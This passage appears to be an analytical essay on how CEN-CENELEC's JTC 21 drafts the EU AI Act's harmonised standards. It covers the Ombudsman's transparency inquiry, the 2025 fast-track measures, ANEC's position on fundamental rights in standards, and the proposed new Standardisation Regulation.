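Head counts are a poor measure of influence. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, but a few editors and regular participants probably do most of the drafting. The questionnaire's answers on time commitments would be more useful here than its answers on affiliation, especially if compared by type of employer. Corporate Europe Observatory also asked about a February 2024 meeting that JTC 21 held in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission answered that the Irish standards body was free to choose the venue and that the next meeting took place at a university in Bath. Meeting in Microsoft's office was unwise for a committee already accused of depending on large technology companies, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft controlled the drafting.

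ANEC's "vast majority" is too strong for the public evidence. Its narrower claim that consumer and other civil society experts are a small minority is much better supported, and nothing the Commission has published contradicts it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory met Commission officials in January 2025, and in May it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS chairs. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. The Commission answered the request for documents on 28 August, saying it did not hold them.

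Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the Commission had not ensured that CEN and CENELEC wrote the AI standards in an open, inclusive and accountable way. It wanted a better balance of interests, and it wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes made public. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's President, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the members' employers. She noted that the AI standards would involve both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards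 bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with recent Court of Justice rulings.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. On the balance of interests, it argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected the expert-group rules because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would shut every company that provides AI systems out of JTC 21.

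This is a good argument against that rule. A committee without anyone who has built an AI system would probably write requirements that nobody could test. But the complaint also asked for disclosure, which would let a company's engineer declare an employer and carry on drafting. The Commission said that releasing minutes and experts' contributions would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and it saw no overriding public interest in doing so. It also said that it held no record of the experts' affiliations and that the effect of disclosing them on the standards bodies' business model "would have to be assessed". Publishing drafts might well reduce the income from selling standards, but a list of the experts' employers seems unlikely to.

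In a second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), dated 30 April, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and what it does to include weaker interests, but that important questions about transparency remained. The Court's ruling on access to finished standards had left open whether agendas, minutes and participant lists must also be public. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

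The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo a meaningful review before it approves them. She also noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested several ways to do so. Two days later her office announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which mentions her request but not the finding of no maladministration.

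The decision is a partial success for each side. The Ombudsman, who is independent, found no fault in the Commission's conduct, but she shares Corporate Europe Observatory's concern about secrecy. Her suggestions are not binding, and her finding covers only the Commission's conduct, so it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. The decision also came too late to open up the drafting of the first AI standard, EN 18286, which the Commission had cited six weeks earlier.

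### The October 2025 measures

While the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to publish the delayed standards faster. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards suspended new AI projects that the Commission had not requested. In mid-October they took further measures, announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

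In one of the October measures, the boards asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". The other measure removed the second, formal vote for any draft that passes the first vote, at the enquiry stage. Such a draft can go straight to publication, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version of the standard instead of revising the text first.

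CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said it had consulted the Annex III organisations, but did not say whether they agreed. Commission officials supported the changes at the Copenhagen meeting and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus, and MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reports opposition from key people involved. According to ETUC's November newsletter, the chair of JTC 21 drew up an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns.

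The change to voting matters most to people outside the committee. The enquiry is their first chance to read a draft, and anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body. But if the draft passes and skips the formal vote, those comments cannot affect the first edition, which may give companies a presumption of conformity for years. ANEC had designed its checklist for the enquiry. Without the formal vote, it also loses a chance to submit an Opinion.

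The small drafting groups create a different problem. Choosing people who are already active saves time, but it tends to favour experts whose employers can spare them. ANEC's experts can still comment when the text reaches the working group, but by then the main choices have been made and there is pressure to finish.

ANEC had asked in July for "timely standardisation not speedy standardisation". It cited Commission figures showing that a harmonised standard takes 6.1 years on average from request to citation, of which the standards bodies spend 3.2 years developing the text. Nearly half of the time passes outside the drafting process, and removing a vote would not shorten it. ANEC also opposed postponing the AI Act's duties. These positions are consistent only if companies can comply with the Act without the standards, as ANEC maintained they could.

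EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to reach this stage, needed a formal vote after all because national bodies rejected the draft at the enquiry, partly for fear that their comments would be ignored. This suggests that the enquiry can still protect outsiders, but only if enough national bodies are willing to vote no. For the remaining drafts, a consumer organisation outside JTC 21 may achieve more by persuading its national body to reject a weak text than by submitting careful corrections.

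## What technical standards may decide about fundamental rights

The make-up of JTC 21 matters more because the committee may have to settle questions that are not only technical. The AI Act treats discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights as product risks, much as toy law treats small parts. Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether it was risky to leave such matters to private bodies. The European Commission (2025) answered that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for harmonised standards, and that it had told CEN and CENELEC in its request to gather expertise in the subject. Gornet and Maxwell analysed how harmonised standards and the CE mark, long used for product safety, are becoming tools for protecting rights. No law sets a limit for discrimination comparable to the limit for lead in toys, which a laboratory can test against.

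### Where ANEC draws the line

In its July 2025 reply on the Standardisation Regulation, ANEC said that harmonised standards should not define or legally interpret ethical values or the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It said they should also not cover religion, ideology or matters that employers and unions settle between themselves.

ANEC cites as a precedent DIN 820-1, which sets out the German standards body's principles for its own work. Under these principles, standards may not define ethical values but may deal with their technical implementation, with AI mentioned as an example. A standard could therefore require a provider to check whether its training data under-represents older women, but it could not decide what counts as unlawful discrimination against them.

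The German rule supports ANEC only in part. In ANEC's summary, it covers ethical values, political decisions and legislation, but does not name fundamental rights. ANEC had good reason to add them, because Charter rights are law and courts already have the job of interpreting them, whereas people can disagree about ethical values indefinitely.

Giovannini took the same position at the November 2025 event, where, according to CEN-CENELEC, she called for safeguards so that harmonised standards "remain technical tools and do not set legal or ethical norms". The wording comes from CEN-CENELEC's summary, but the record contains no clearer statement from her on this question. Read literally, her demand conflicts with *James Elliott*, in which the Court of Justice had held nine years earlier that harmonised standards are part of EU law. It makes more sense as a demand that the content of standards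 be limited to explaining how to comply with norms that legislators have set.

### A gap in approval rates

An invented example shows how hard this line is to apply. A bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The system approves 600 of the men (60%) and 450 of the women (45%), so the women's approval rate is 0.75 times the men's.

A standard can require the system's provider to calculate this ratio, and can specify how many applicants are needed for a reliable figure and what to record. Someone must still decide whether 0.75 is acceptable. If JTC 21 wrote a threshold of 0.8 into the standard, following a rule of thumb from US hiring guidelines of 1978, the system would fail. With a threshold of 0.7, it would pass, and the provider could gain a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's requirements on bias. ANEC's position is most convincing here, because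 engineering cannot settle the choice between 0.7 and 0.8.

EU equality law contains no such number. A court would ask whether an apparently neutral criterion, such as an unbroken employment record, puts women at a particular disadvantage. If so, it would ask whether the bank has a legitimate aim and pursues it by appropriate and necessary means. The same ratio could be lawful for one type of loan and unlawful for another.

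But choosing how to measure the gap is not neutral either. Suppose that 700 of the men and 500 of the women would repay the loan, and the system approves 560 of those men and 400 of those women. An applicant who would repay then has an 80% chance of approval, whether male or female. (The other approvals, 40 men and 50 women, go to people who would default.) By this measure there is no gap. A committee that prescribes one measure and leaves out the other has largely decided the case, although it has neither defined discrimination nor set a threshold. ANEC distinguishes between applying a right and defining it, but the committee cannot use that distinction to choose a measure.

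The standard could set no threshold and only require the provider to report both figures. This would respect ANEC's limit, but it would leave the judgement to the provider, which for a credit-scoring system also carries out its own conformity assessment. A consumer organisation might well prefer a threshold set by a committee on which it at least has a seat.

A standard also has less legal power over rights than ANEC implies. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements, so a woman the bank refuses can still sue under equality law. The court need not accept the committee's threshold. In practice, though, few rejected applicants learn the approval rates of other groups, so the threshold would probably determine the outcome in most cases.

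### What ANEC wanted in 2021

ANEC had seemed to want almost the opposite four years earlier, when it wrote in its July 2021 comments on the AI Act that European standards should directly address EU values and fundamental rights instead of simply copying international standards. It described standards as a way to build principles into products, and gave privacy by design as its example.

The two positions are compatible, since privacy by design applies a right that the law has already defined. But ANEC's main worry in 2021 was that committees would import international standards that did not reflect European rights, and by 2024 it was that committees would interpret those rights themselves.

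ANEC's 2021 call for measurable requirements is harder to reconcile with the later limit. A measurable requirement on bias in the bank's system needs a number, but the committee may not choose it under that limit. ANEC would have the legislators set the number, since it wrote in 2025 that standardisation requests must not delegate political decisions, such as those on safety limits.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but it sets no limit on how large a bias may be. JTC 21 can therefore choose a numerical limit, which ANEC says the committee has no authority to do, or write a standard about procedure, which is much harder to test objectively.

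The legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac argued in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI standards must take fundamental rights into account, because the high risks they are meant to reduce include infringements of those rights. She also accepted that some criticisms of the standardisation process are valid and need an answer. ANEC does not propose keeping rights out of standards altogether, which her argument would rule out. The checklist from its October 2025 webinar on fundamental rights would have little use if standards had to avoid the subject.

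### The proposal for a governance act

The background to ANEC's limit is a 2023 study that Micklitz wrote for ANEC and BEUC, with funding from Stiftung Mercator. He called fundamental rights "omnipresent but underdeveloped" in the proposed AI Act, discussed "red lines" for what standards may cover, and drafted a "Standardisation Governance Act" to amend the 2012 Regulation. He assumed that there is no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them requires the AI industry's competence. He therefore did not test the more radical view that the AI Act should not have relied on standards to protect rights.

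Six months later, ANEC and BEUC's *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024) took up the name and several of the ideas. The two organisations had also commissioned the earlier text, so the agreement between the two texts is not independent confirmation. Giovannini was not the named contact this time.

The 2024 paper lists the same forbidden subjects as ANEC's 2025 reply, and adds a test that would apply before any standard exists. A recital in the 2012 Regulation already says that legislation must define its requirements precisely if harmonised standards are to support it, but recitals are not binding. ANEC and BEUC wanted to make this a binding rule. Under their proposal, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, would give an opinion on whether the field is suitable for harmonised standards and whether the planned law is specific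 enough.

ANEC and BEUC used the proposed AI Act to show why such a test was necessary. The proposal required providers to examine data for "possible biases" without defining bias, and to make systems "sufficiently transparent" without specifying how much transparency was enough. Judging by ANEC and BEUC's account, the proposal would probably have failed the test.

They did not explain what the Commission should have done next. It could have written detailed rules for every use from recruitment to credit, but these would have taken years to write and quickly become outdated. Or it could have kept the general duties without standards, leaving each company to interpret the law until a court ruled. Neither option would obviously protect consumers better than a flawed standard.

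The paper also asked for a power to keep the drafting of a standard in Europe, because CEN and CENELEC can hand this work to the international bodies. ANEC and BEUC claimed that IEC had drafted the "vast majority" of CENELEC's harmonised standards, which slightly overstates a clear majority. By their figures, 721 (55%) were identical to IEC publications, 194 (15%) were based on them and 399 (30%) had no reference to them.

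This request is better supported by the Commission's decision to reject ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, partly because of its concept of risk. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation usually relates to its own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A lending system with an unnoticed bias against women may pose little risk to the bank's objectives but a serious risk to the women it turns down. A seemingly technical definition can therefore affect whose interests count, although ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess a system's effects on people.

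### Who checks the drafts

The Commission's checklist for finished standards already covers whether a standard interprets the law. This is close to ANEC's own limit, so the remaining dispute is largely about who checks.

In other sectors, HAS consultants have done much of this assessment. According to ANEC and BEUC, a private consultancy hires them, they are usually technical experts, and the Standardisation Regulation does not define their role. Only 27.58% of their assessments between 2016 and 2020 were positive, and the Commission said the rest were not mainly because the standards fit poorly with EU law. ANEC and BEUC took the figure as a sign that the system was not working. It could equally show that the consultants were catching faults in the standards, as intended.

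ANEC wants a permanent and independent body inside the Commission to replace them. Besides engineers, it would include lawyers with expertise in fundamental rights, sociologists, and specialists in accessibility, gender and consumer issues. In the 2024 version of the proposal, a "Standardisation Scrutiny Board" would publish its assessments and examine how each standard was developed. It could give a draft a negative assessment because one company had too much influence on the discussion. This would be a strong power for AI standards, because outsiders can find out so little about who wrote what in JTC 21.

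For the AI standards, the Commission has already replaced the consultants with its own staff. About a dozen officials carried out the trial run in February 2025, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that the exercise confirmed it has the expertise for the final assessments. The officials found problems with the level of detail and with how the drafts fitted together, which technical reviewers are well placed to notice. An equality lawyer might have asked, for example, why the provider of the bank's system compares men with women but not younger with older applicants.

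This arrangement gives ANEC part of what it wanted. The reviewers are in-house, but the Commission described their expertise as knowledge of AI and standardisation procedures, which is narrower than ANEC's list. They are also close to the drafting. Five of the seven officials who observe JTC 21 come from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance, which the Commission named among those with the expertise for the assessments. Officials who have advised a committee for years may find it hard to tell its members that the result does not satisfy the law.

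Their closeness has advantages too. The Commission says its observers catch problems early that would otherwise lead to rejection at the end, as often happened with the HAS consultants. ANEC itself wrote that the officials' participation had been of "considerable value". A separate board would be more independent but would know less about why a committee had chosen a particular wording. The Commission could keep its observers and give the final assessment to people who had not advised the committee, which would meet most of ANEC's concern with few drawbacks.

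ANEC also wants the Regulation to state that the Commission has final responsibility for whether standards comply with EU law and the Charter. The Commission already accepts much of this. It told the Ombudsman that *James Elliott* underscored its "final responsibility" for quality control and due diligence, although it denies responsibility for technical content. In a case like the bank's, if the Commission cited a standard with a threshold of 0.7, it could currently defend itself by calling the number technical content. A clear rule on final responsibility would make that defence much weaker.

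### The new Standardisation Regulation

In 2025 ANEC preferred that the 2012 Regulation be amended rather than fully revised. It later supported changes that would strengthen the system without overhauling it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. On 6 October 2026 the Commission went further and announced a proposal for an entirely new regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, lists problems with the 2012 Regulation, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and slow adaptation to software. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

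ANEC's position and its factsheet on the reform predate the proposal, so they indicate only what ANEC is likely to welcome or oppose in it.

Of ANEC's requests, the proposal comes closest to meeting those on participation. ANEC had complained that the current rules require only efforts to include weaker interests. European and national standards bodies would have stronger obligations to ensure that civil society, small companies, academics and public authorities take part effectively, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The national obligation matters most to ANEC because national bodies hold the votes.

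Standards organisations would also have to publish a list of all the stakeholders who help develop each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technologies. Such lists would provide some of the openness that the European Ombudsman called for in November. They could also settle the argument about who sits in JTC 21, provided they show who employs the experts and who pays the consultants.

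These obligations will achieve little if consumer groups cannot afford to use them. ANEC had asked legislators to name the Annex III organisations in the Regulation as recipients of funding, so that those organisations could plan further ahead. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which SBS published with two partner organisations on 3 December, welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies.

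ANEC and the Commission disagree more about speed. The Commission expects its measures to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. By the figures ANEC cites, drafting takes 3.2 of the current 6.1 years. If the whole cut came from drafting, that stage would last little more than a year, and consumer groups with few experts would struggle to follow the work. ANEC would have much less reason to object if the Commission shortened the other 2.9 years, which include the Commission's own assessment.

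EUbusiness reports two other measures that could trouble ANEC. One would let companies use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is still being prepared. In its factsheet, ANEC accepts alternatives to full standards only as a last resort and with full stakeholder involvement. Without that involvement, the bank's provider might rely on an interim threshold before any consumer group had commented on it.

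The Commission could also turn to standards organisations other than the three official European ones. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ welcomes this because many important software standards come from them. ANEC would then have to follow the work at more organisations with the same small staff. It has said that any alternative process must provide for democratic legitimacy, legal scrutiny and representation of the public interest.

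The Commission proposes free access, through dedicated repositories, to standards developed under EU law. This goes further than ANEC's latest request, in the factsheet, for "controlled read-only access". In 2024 ANEC and BEUC wanted the texts to be freely accessible, so ANEC apparently softened its demand shortly before the Commission adopted something like the original.

The two requests that bear most directly on fundamental rights are a clause on the Commission's final responsibility and a multidisciplinary body to assess drafts. EUbusiness and ΕΕΛΛΑΚ report neither. The nearest equivalent they mention is a Centre of Excellence, which would organise the Commission's standardisation work and coordinate its relations with the standards organisations. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ writes that the appointments and working arrangements still need to be developed. Parliament and the Council could therefore give the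 centre the task of assessing drafts and require it to employ the rights lawyers and consumer specialists ANEC wants.
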